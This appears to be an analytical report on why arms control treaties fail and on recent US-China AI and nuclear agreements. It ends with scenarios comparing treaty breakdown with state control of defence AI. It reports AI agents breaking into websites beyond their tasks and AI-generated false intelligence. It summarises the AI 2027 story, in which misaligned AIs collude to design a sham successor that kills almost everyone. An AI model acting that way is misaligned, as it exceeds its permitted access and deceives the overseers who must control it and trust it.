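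Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, thinks the treaty had failed long before 2001. American officials had hoped that the Soviet Union would not build large offensive forces if American cities had no defences. But after signing, he writes, the Soviet Union carried out its greatest build-up of missiles designed to destroy American weapons. The timing alone doesn't prove much, since the treaty never limited offensive missiles and both countries were already fitting theirs with several warheads. But he is right that the treaty did little to slow the missile race, and it may even have encouraged some of the spending. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that officials were using the arms talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures" (quoted in Perkovich). American presidents have often had to promise money for unrestricted weapons to win support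 for limits on others.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 to 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty grew out of an offer that few people expected the Soviet Union to accept. In 1981 Richard Perle, a hawkish Pentagon official, persuaded President Reagan to propose that both sides give up all their intermediate-range missiles. Perkovich thinks one motive was to win votes in Congress for new weapons by appearing to pursue arms control. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed six years later, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

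The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other when they signed the INF Treaty in 1987. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman describes American officials meeting Reagan in a Miami hotel that September and arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity with similar questions in mind. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. A government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate. If a political upheaval makes it less sure, it may risk an agreement, as long as it gets intensive monitoring. On this view, political change can create arms control treaties as well as destroy them.

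Over the next thirty years the ban became less useful to both parties. It covered only land-launched missiles, and missiles launched from ships and aircraft became able to do much of the same work. Other countries, China most of all, built the weapons that the United States and Russia had given up. In 2017 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it. Russian officials had complained since the 2000s that the ban bound Russia but not its neighbours.

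In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it, and accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could send inspectors to settle the matter. Obama stayed in the treaty and pressed Russia to comply. President Trump withdrew in August 2019, after the NATO allies had endorsed the accusation against Russia. The next day his defence secretary said he wanted to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Asia, and about two weeks later the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

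Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official under Trump, attributes the withdrawal to Russia's violation. The violation clearly mattered, but only one of the two presidents who faced the same missile withdrew. The United States would also have had to leave the treaty, or at least change it, to put missiles in Asia, even if Russia had complied. So the violation may have been partly a reason to leave and partly an opportunity.

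A changed balance may also explain the violation. Perkovich argues that if the balance shifts in one party's favour, the other will become interested in cheating or withdrawing, and he suggests that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. He calls secret cheating illegitimate but thinks it can be a sign that the terms need adjusting. It is hard to see how anyone could have adjusted these terms, since China would have had to destroy most of its missiles in exchange for a promise that the United States and Russia had already made to each other. Power, politics and technology all contributed to the treaty's collapse, and any ranking of them would be a guess.

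After the American exit, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless American ones appeared first, but it dropped that promise in August 2025. The treaty had ended six years earlier, so the promise was only voluntary, although The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* describes the move as Russia suspending its obligations. The same article warns that the returning missiles will give leaders less time to decide whether an attack is real.

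### The Biological Weapons Convention since 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force and has more than 180 parties. It bans them from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has never had inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union became its depositaries, which keep the original text and receive other countries' ratifications.

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. It had made such weapons for decades, and soon after signing the convention in 1972 it set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide a major expansion. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people,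 and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union violated the convention throughout those two decades, though the treaty remained legally in force. Soviet diplomats attended its review conferences and no government gave notice of withdrawal, so the treaty's formal record looked good. Perkovich says only that Russia did not "comply fully" with the convention, which greatly understates the Soviet violations.

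A power shift is hard to blame for this, because the Soviet Union expanded its programme almost as soon as it had signed, before the balance had time to change. New technology encouraged the expansion. Genetic engineering arrived in the early 1970s and raised the prospect of diseases that resist vaccines and antibiotics. According to scientists who later defected, many people in the programme also believed, wrongly, that the Americans were secretly doing the same. Nixon had in fact ended the American programme in 1969. His decision may have made cheating more attractive to Soviet leaders, because a secret weapon is more useful when the other side has given up its own.

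The main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention was that nobody could check compliance. In the 1990s British and American experts visited some of Biopreparat's sites, but Russia never let them into its military laboratories. Negotiators then spent six years drafting an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would expose military and commercial secrets without catching violators. This is the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, extended to commercial secrets.

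The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1980 onwards but never left the treaty. Leaving would have gained it nothing, because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack and didn't want biological weapons of its own. When it left the INF Treaty in 2019 over a Russian violation, it did want the missiles that the treaty banned. A discovered violation seems much more likely to end a treaty if the injured party also wants the forbidden weapon. Since militaries badly want AI, evidence of cheating on an AI treaty could easily end it.

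### The cases side by side

The table scores each treaty on the three tests of whether a treaty holds.

| Treaty | In force? | Compliance? | Purpose? | Main source of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits | Until the end of 1936 | Mostly, though Japan understated the weight of some ships | Stopped the battleship race but diverted it into cruisers and aircraft | Politics in Japan, with some fear of American rebuilding |
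| ABM Treaty | Until June 2002 | Yes at the end, after an earlier Soviet violation | Kept both countries vulnerable but did not slow the race in offensive missiles | American power and politics |
| INF Treaty | Until August 2019 | Not by Russia, according to the United States and NATO | Removed a class of missiles for decades but never covered China | Power, politics and technology together |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, since 1975 | Not by the Soviet Union | Discouraged many states but not the one with the largest programme | Secrecy, helped by new technology |

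In three of the four cases, a party left after the balance of power had changed or when it was about to. But the changes differed widely. Japan was the weaker country and feared losing a temporary advantage. The United States left the ABM Treaty when it was far ahead, and left the INF Treaty partly because a third country was catching up. Some balance of power is always changing, so an explanation that covers a state growing stronger, a state growing weaker and a rival outside the treaty will fit almost any exit.

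Countries can also leave agreements without any such change. Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although Iran was complying and had not suddenly become stronger or weaker. Perkovich blames Trump's loathing of Obama, who had negotiated it, and his mistaken belief that he could force Iran into a better deal. Leaving was easier because the agreement was not a treaty, but presidents didn't need Congress to leave the ABM or INF treaties either. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but doesn't specify who can end one.

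### What larger studies find

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, collected 488 exits from international organisations since 1914, about a fifth of them suspensions and the rest withdrawals. They find that states are more likely to withdraw when their preferred policies have moved away from those of other members, and when their power is declining relative to others. They find no consistent link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, which the press often blames.

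The finding about declining power draws on a century of evidence and is close to what the theory of commitment problems predicts. The study describes exit mostly as a bargaining move. By some counts, states carry out only about one in ten of their threats to withdraw, and about half of the states that do leave eventually return. In 2018, for example, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, got cheaper terms and stayed. Japan's demand for naval equality and Clinton's attempt to amend the ABM Treaty also look like attempts to get better terms before giving up on a treaty, but the other parties refused in both cases.

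The findings may not carry over to arms control. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied organisations with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes two-party treaties such as the ABM and INF treaties, as well as naval limits that had no permanent staff. A state that leaves a postal union can rejoin a few years later and find it much as it was, but once a state has left a missile treaty, both sides may build missiles they won't want to destroy. The ABM case also contradicts their main finding about power, because the rising state was the one that left.

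In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert (2024) compared 22 agreements made since the First World War, including the interwar naval treaties. He checked each for four conditions and looked for combinations that tended to go with failure. Agreements were more likely to fail when rival great powers limited each other's national forces, and also when great-power rivals gave no outside body a part in running the agreement. Lippert argues that such limits fix the military balance at one moment, so as technology and alliances change, a party may lose ground even though everyone is complying.

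This is discouraging for anyone who wants the United States and China to cap each other's computing power, because a cap would be this kind of agreement. But four conditions, each present or absent, make 16 possible combinations, so 22 agreements provide fewer than two cases per combination on average. Classifying one or two agreements differently might change the result. The wider record also gives some reason for hope. The Global Governance Institute's *Stabilizing Europe's Security Architecture after the Russo-Ukraine War* counts about 30 such agreements in Europe over the same period and considers roughly half of them at least somewhat successful.

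Legal form may help an agreement last. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, finds that American agreements approved by the Senate as treaties survive longer than executive agreements, which the president makes without that approval. He attributes this to the political difficulty of winning the Senate's consent. Presidents presumably seek that consent mainly for commitments they expect to keep, so relabelling a weak agreement as a treaty would not strengthen it. Bang-Jensen, in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, likewise argues that whether states leave a treaty depends partly on how legally binding it is, and also on features of the states themselves, such as political trust.

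Withdrawing from a treaty has consequences for a state, but they don't seem to be severe. Schmidt, using all the treaties registered with the United Nations, estimates that after a state withdraws, the treaty's other members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. That loss would matter little to a government that believed its survival was at stake. Russia signed a new arms treaty with the United States in May 2002, during the notice period for the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

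### How far the record can be trusted

The four cases here are a small and unrepresentative sample. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. People remember the naval limits and the ABM and INF treaties largely because they broke down or caused a public quarrel. A treaty that adapted quietly to a new balance of power would attract less attention, as would one that limited something nobody wanted. Choosing famous failures therefore makes treaties look more fragile than they are. The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that treaties can also look stronger than they are, since others that seem healthy may have been violated without a defector revealing it.

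The causes are also hard to separate, even in these well-documented cases. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) lists intensifying rivalry, suspected violations and new weapons as the pressures behind recent collapses. Each one can cause the others. A new weapon alarms a rival, which helps hawkish politicians, who then fund more new weapons. Bush's decision to leave the ABM Treaty in 2001 required better interceptors, a weaker Russia and a Republican president who wanted missile defence, and there is no way to test how much each contributed.

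The comparison with AI is weakest on speed. Japan gave notice of withdrawal 12 years after the Washington treaty was signed, and Bush gave notice 29 years after the ABM Treaty. The United States left the INF Treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. During these periods governments tried to amend the terms, complained to allies and prepared for the limits to end. Those efforts mostly failed, but they gave each side time to see what the other was doing, and none of these exits led directly to an attack.

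A faster shift would leave less time for all of this. It could also lead fewer states to withdraw, because a state that falls behind within a few months may never get the chance to act, or may not realise that it has fallen behind. The old cases can't settle which effect would be stronger, but they do show how much time earlier treaties gave states to respond. Japan's rivals had two years' warning before the naval limits lapsed, and seven before they could meet the *Yamato* at sea. A state that gave three months' notice under a compute treaty could have its chips ready and start training on the day the treaty ended.

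## What has replaced the last US-Russian nuclear treaty, and does it bind anyone?

No treaty has replaced New START, which expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had known that date since February 2021, when they used the treaty's one permitted extension. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents have since promised to talk about nuclear risks, and the American and Chinese governments have announced several understandings about AI, but none of these legally obliges anyone to limit a weapon.

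### How New START ended

Under New START, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 long-range missiles and bombers. Each could use satellites to count most of the other's silos, submarines and bombers, but not to see how many warheads a missile carried. Inspectors therefore visited a base, chose a missile and counted its warheads.

Inspections stopped long before the treaty ended. Both governments paused them in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia closed its bases to American inspectors, complaining that sanctions and closed airspace kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. That November it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission where the two sides were to discuss the dispute.

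Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, saying that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. The attacks came in December 2022, four months after Russia shut the inspectors out, so they can't have been its original reason for doing so. But Putin's worry about inspections of the bases is a clear case of the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

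Russia said it would stay within New START's numerical limits. The United States said the same, though it stopped sending Russia much of the data the treaty required. When the treaty expired, there had been no inspections for almost six years. In January 2025 the US State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. A small excess would not have changed the military balance, but without inspections, American officials would have become less certain each year about how small any excess was.

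In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did too. Trump turned him down, as Kimball recounts in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China. Accepting the offer would have had little downside for the United States and would have given negotiators a year to work on something better. Still, there was a case for refusing, because the offer would not have restored inspections and would have left China free to keep building. In February 2026 the Kremlin said both governments agreed that arms talks should start quickly. By December, Kimball writes, no negotiations had begun with Russia or China.

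New START ended for reasons unrelated to AI. A pandemic stopped the inspections, the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming, and the American government wanted a treaty that covered China's growing arsenal. China's growth is a power shift, but a familiar kind that also weakened the INF Treaty. New START's end is therefore no evidence that AI breaks treaties. But without the treaty, if AI now makes missiles easier to find or warnings harder to trust, no agreed ceiling will limit how many weapons the United States and Russia deploy in response.

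The United States and Russia still have some obligations. They continue to carry out a range of risk-reduction measures that they negotiated during the Cold War, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also requires them to pursue negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race, but it sets no deadline or numerical limit.

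### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met together for the first time, for 80 minutes on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In a joint "declaration toward peace", they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

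The declaration sets no limits, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that it lays out no steps towards them. In its other main points, none of them about nuclear weapons, the three presidents endorsed unspecified reforms to the United Nations, announced plans to produce more petroleum and criticised the International Criminal Court.

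Kimball calls the nuclear language useful but "woefully insufficient". The same three countries, with Britain and France, endorsed the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence in January 2022, and that time they also said they wanted to make progress on disarmament. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month. The five countries have held the dialogue, called the P5 process, since 2010, and Kimball says it has produced no tangible results on arms control. They met again in New York in October 2026. When the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) appeared the following month, no government had publicly described what they discussed.

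Heads of state have never met through the P5 process, so the presidents' involvement might help. Kimball wants them to use the process to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to put more warheads on existing missiles and bombers. This promise would block the quickest way to expand an arsenal, because a country can add warheads to existing missiles faster than it can build new missiles.

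ECFR is more hopeful and sees the declaration as a possible political foundation for modest agreements. The easiest would be an agreement to warn each other before launching certain missiles and space rockets. The United States and Russia already have one, as do China and Russia. China has rejected calls to commit to any more, but it voluntarily warned the United States before testing long-range missiles over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a counterpart to the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed around the clock to exchange messages.

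ECFR's most ambitious suggestion is that the United States, Russia and China voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar whom ECFR cites, thinks China is unlikely to reach 700 even if it loads every launcher it has. The limit would therefore be easy for China to accept, but it would mainly restrain the United States and Russia. ECFR also warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

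The early signs from China and Russia have not been encouraging. China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat this condition in the remarks China released before the meeting, which might have signalled a change, but Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. Soon afterwards, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described trilateral negotiations at this stage as "neither fair nor realistic".

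The day after the summit, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the declaration might become a starting point of some kind, but that he saw no grounds to say negotiations would begin soon or to discuss their format. Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026) adds that he ruled out an early start to formal talks, whether with the United States alone or with China as well.

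American and Chinese officials have been talking quietly about China's arsenal and an American accusation that China secretly conducted a small nuclear test in June 2020. CNN reported in October that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. Such visits would matter more than anything in the Shenzhen declaration because they would let each side check something. But senior Chinese officials denied CNN's report that they had proposed the visits. Two days after that report, an American official publicly repeated the accusation at the United Nations, in a presentation that several diplomats called confrontational.

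### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California, and officials followed up in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation in Switzerland dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap.

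In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision, not the satellites, radars and analysts that inform it. It is therefore much narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how people often describe it. If an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack and a president ordered retaliation because of it, neither country would have broken the commitment.

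Mistakes of this kind are plausible. The War on the Rocks article (2026) that quotes the statement also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that reportedly nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026. It adds that some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have been more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

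The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries in the spring of 2026. The first formal dialogue was held in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so the same people discuss AI accidents, tariffs and chips.

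Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House and Chinese foreign ministry accounts are similar, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither account defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what notifications the two sides would give each other.

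After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a further understanding, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the interview, first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and second that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. An AI system that chose a single truck to bomb without human involvement would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second.

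The American state broadcaster VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI should always remain under human control, which is more general and doesn't mention military operations. International law can recognise an oral agreement, but Bessent didn't claim that this one was legally binding. Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

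The next round of the dialogue was due in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, described what the talks might settle. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Settling that last point would give the channel a penalty, which the September announcements lacked. Bessent's stated aims were milder. He expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

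The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the US and Chinese governments had set 27 November as the date for a round of their AI dialogue. Three days before that, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) said the round was due that month. It remains unclear whether the meeting went ahead or produced anything.

### Four tests for a nominal agreement

Whether an agreement is nominal depends on what the parties would have done without it, which nobody can observe. It helps to ask four questions about each agreement instead.

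1. Does it state a limit?
2. Can the other side check it?
3. Does breaking it carry a cost?
4. Has anyone changed their behaviour because of it?

A change in behaviour matters most, but it can take years to show. The other questions are easier to answer soon after an announcement, and the answers help predict whether behaviour will change.

Even New START had a mixed effect on behaviour. When it came into force in 2011, the United States had 882 deployed missiles and bombers carrying 1,800 warheads, so it had to make cuts. Russia had 521 carrying 1,537 warheads, already below both limits. The limits capped Russia's future growth, but the biggest immediate change in its behaviour was letting American inspectors count its warheads.

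| Agreement | States a limit? | Can the other side check it? | Does breaking it carry a cost? | Has anyone changed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START, before inspections stopped | Yes, on warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Yes, with inspections, satellites and shared data | Yes, the other side could stop observing the limits | Yes, especially the United States |
| US-Chinese statement on nuclear use, November 2024 | Yes, a human must control the decision | No | None beyond embarrassment | No visible change |
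| AI dialogue, September 2026 | No | Only whether the other side attends | Little | Slightly, since officials have begun to meet |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | No | Partly, if a victim discovers an incident that the other side didn't report | None agreed | No visible change |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | No | Only whether talks take place | None beyond embarrassment | No visible change |
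| Understanding on military decisions, as Bessent described it, November 2026 | Loosely, a human must be "involved" | No | None beyond embarrassment | No visible change |

The 2024 statement sets a clearer limit than the other newer agreements. But the United States had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so it made no new commitment in the statement. China may have given up more, since it had said less in public about the role of AI in its nuclear forces. Outsiders can't tell, because American inspectors would have to see how a Chinese launch order travels from the leadership to a missile crew, and China is very unlikely to show them.

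Bessent's understanding has the same problem, and its central word is much weaker. If an AI system proposes 200 targets in an hour and an officer approves each one, the officer has 18 seconds per target, probably enough to click a button but not to check whether a building is a barracks or a school. A human would still have been involved in all 200 decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

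By these tests, the Shenzhen declaration and the two promises about human control look nominal so far. The dialogue and the incident channel are harder to judge, because an emergency may be the only real test of them. They could change what governments do in an emergency without limiting any weapon.

### Why these agreements may still be worth having

War on the Rocks argues for judging the September agreements as confidence-building measures, since neither would restrain AI development or alter the balance of power. The United States and the Soviet Union began adopting such measures in earnest after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. They agreed to set up a hotline the following June, after only eight months, which was faster than they reached any treaty limiting their long-range missiles.

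American leaders used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misreading what American forces were doing. The hotline let the two governments explain themselves, but it didn't remove the danger. In October 1973 the United States still raised the alert level of its forces, including nuclear ones, when it feared that Soviet troops would intervene.

In 1972 the two navies also agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents at sea. The nuclear risk reduction centres date from 1987, and on 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to reassure Russia that its heightened defence readiness was not aimed at Russia. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. These arrangements have lasted longer than most of the treaties that limited weapons, probably because they are easy to keep and a government has little to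 gain by ending them.

These measures also have clear limits. A state can stop cooperating at any time, as Russia did in 2023 when it announced it would no longer share information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interfering in the American election, but a hotline warning carries no penalty. War on the Rocks also cautions that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

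A message can also fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks earlier, but nobody passed the notice on to the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. Officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear response. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, similarly asks who will sit at each end of the AI channel.

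China has been a less dependable partner in this than the Soviet Union was. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The two countries held arms control talks that November, but China later declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China might well stop answering an AI channel during a crisis, when it would be most useful.

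More encouragingly, the American and Chinese governments can evidently keep some channels open while they disagree about other things. Military officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication. Their naval officers then held annual talks on safety at sea in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Those talks went ahead although the US government had just tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, over China's objections.

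An AI channel could be useful because AI can create an incident that no government intended. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be that an AI agent from one country, a system that carries out tasks online by itself, had broken into websites in the other. Australia, a US ally, has already reported that an agent from the American company OpenAI breached a government health data portal. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the United States had attacked them.

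Suppose AI agents escape from a company in Arden and damage Boral's power grid. If Arden's government calls to say it was an accident, Boral has little reason to believe it, because a government that had attacked deliberately would say the same. Arden would be more convincing if it also sent the agents' activity logs and helped to shut them down, since an attacker would not want to end its own attack. But the logs might reveal how Arden's best systems work. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, which is the same trade-off between transparency and security on a smaller scale.

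A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo says both countries would first need rules that make their big AI companies report serious incidents to their governments. Even prompt reporting might come too late. OpenAI says its agents attacked the website Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and that it did not work out until 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the target had been in China, the American government could have sincerely denied for a week that any American system was involved.

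## How does breakdown compare with a managed move to state-controlled defence AI?

A government that ran the most capable AI might discover an attack like the one on Hugging Face sooner, and could promise a rival to prevent the next one without needing to persuade a company. This is part of the case for state-controlled defence AI, meaning advanced military AI where a government, rather than a private company, controls development or deployment.

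States could arrive at such control in an orderly way or in a panic. In a breakdown, one state gains a lead in AI, and its rivals stop trusting the limits they have signed, as Boral's generals did. The rivals build more weapons or sabotage the leader's data centres. An agreement comes late, if at all, and either records the new balance of power or hides continuing competition.

A managed transition is a planned move of advanced AI into state control. One government takes control of its military AI, its rivals do the same, and they negotiate limits while none of them is far ahead. The timing matters because, in Powell's theory, a bargain fails when the expected shift in power is too large.

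No country has fully gone through either a breakdown or a managed move to state-controlled defence AI, so the most detailed accounts are fictional. Anyone writing such a scenario has to decide who signs the treaty, who checks compliance and what happens when somebody cheats. A scenario can show that events are conceivable but not that they are likely, and each detail that makes it more convincing also makes it less probable.

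### Breakdown in *AI 2027*

The best-known of these stories is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. It considered 2027 the single most likely year for the story's events, but thought they could unfold up to five times faster or slower. The story has two endings, and the United States and China reach an agreement in both.

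The scenario centres on two invented companies, OpenBrain in the US and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China starts to nationalise its AI research, gathering its best researchers and much of its compute in a guarded zone beside a nuclear power station. The US government moves more slowly. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough chips run it. The President considers nationalising OpenBrain, but advisers from the technology industry warn that this would ruin a productive company. He instead tightens the security terms of its military contract and authorises cyber attacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because its computers are cut off from outside networks.

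By August, AI is doing most of the research at both OpenBrain and DeepCent. DeepCent is two months behind and has 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, compared with OpenBrain's 20 per cent. American diplomats discuss what an arms control treaty for AI might look like, but the administration would rather increase its lead, and Chinese diplomatic approaches fail. The Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres.

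In October a newspaper reveals that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The government sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee OpenBrain, and the story branches when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

A month later DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. The President turns him down because America is winning. The refusal is unpleasant but fairly believable, because a state that expects to be much stronger next year has little reason to accept a deal now, however good it is by current standards.

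Each country's AI then warns of the other's new weapons, so both countries hand more and more of their forces to AI. In 2029 they agree to stop the build-up. The AI systems propose the central provision, under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace both systems and promote both countries' interests. International monitors watch the United States replace the chips that ran its old AI.

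The agreement is a sham. Both countries' AIs were misaligned, and they designed Consensus-1 to serve their own goals so that they would not have to fight each other. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

This treaty would pass two of the three tests for whether a treaty holds, because it is in force and both parties replace their chips as promised. It would completely fail the third test, which is whether it achieves its purpose. The monitors can confirm that the old chips have gone, but not what the new AI will do once it is running everything.

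A reader who thinks AI is unlikely to turn against people can reject the end of this story and still take the earlier parts seriously, because the theft, the failed sabotage and the refused treaty require only ordinary human motives.

### State control in the slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 and returns to a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. The company loses its lead as a result, so the President looks for another way to stay ahead. He uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to close the most advanced projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project explains in a note that this works only because the companies' leaders accept token payments instead of suing, and join OpenBrain's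 new leadership. The oversight committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

December 2027 looks like the ideal moment for a managed transition. Both governments control their leading AI projects and have secured them well, and the two sides' systems are about equally capable. Diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project, an international inspectorate, war and doing nothing.

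States could verify a deal by using spies, switching off chips or fitting chips with tamper-resistant devices. They might even use an AI lie detector when questioning officials about cheating, though few politicians would want this.

A stricter treaty can make cheating more rewarding, as the AI Futures Project points out. Suppose a country hides 5 per cent of its chips in a secret data centre. If the treaty switches off all the others, the hidden chips can do research that nobody else is doing, and over time the country that hides more chips gains an advantage. If the other 95 per cent keep running under supervision, the secret site has to compete with a legal programme 19 times its size.

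The engineers think devices on the chips could work if each country helped design the other's devices and inspected them regularly. But the governments agree on nothing, because neither wants to look as if it is giving in and neither believes the devices can guarantee the other's honesty.

China wants a deal at this point because of the American takeover. The President's order raised OpenBrain's compute from twice DeepCent's to five times. The two countries' AIs are equal in December, but AI now does all the research, so the side with more chips will soon pull ahead. Chinese leaders consider going to war if they can't get a mutual slowdown. In this story, state control causes the power shift that makes China desperate, and it gives the United States a reason to wait, even though it was supposed to make a bargain easier.

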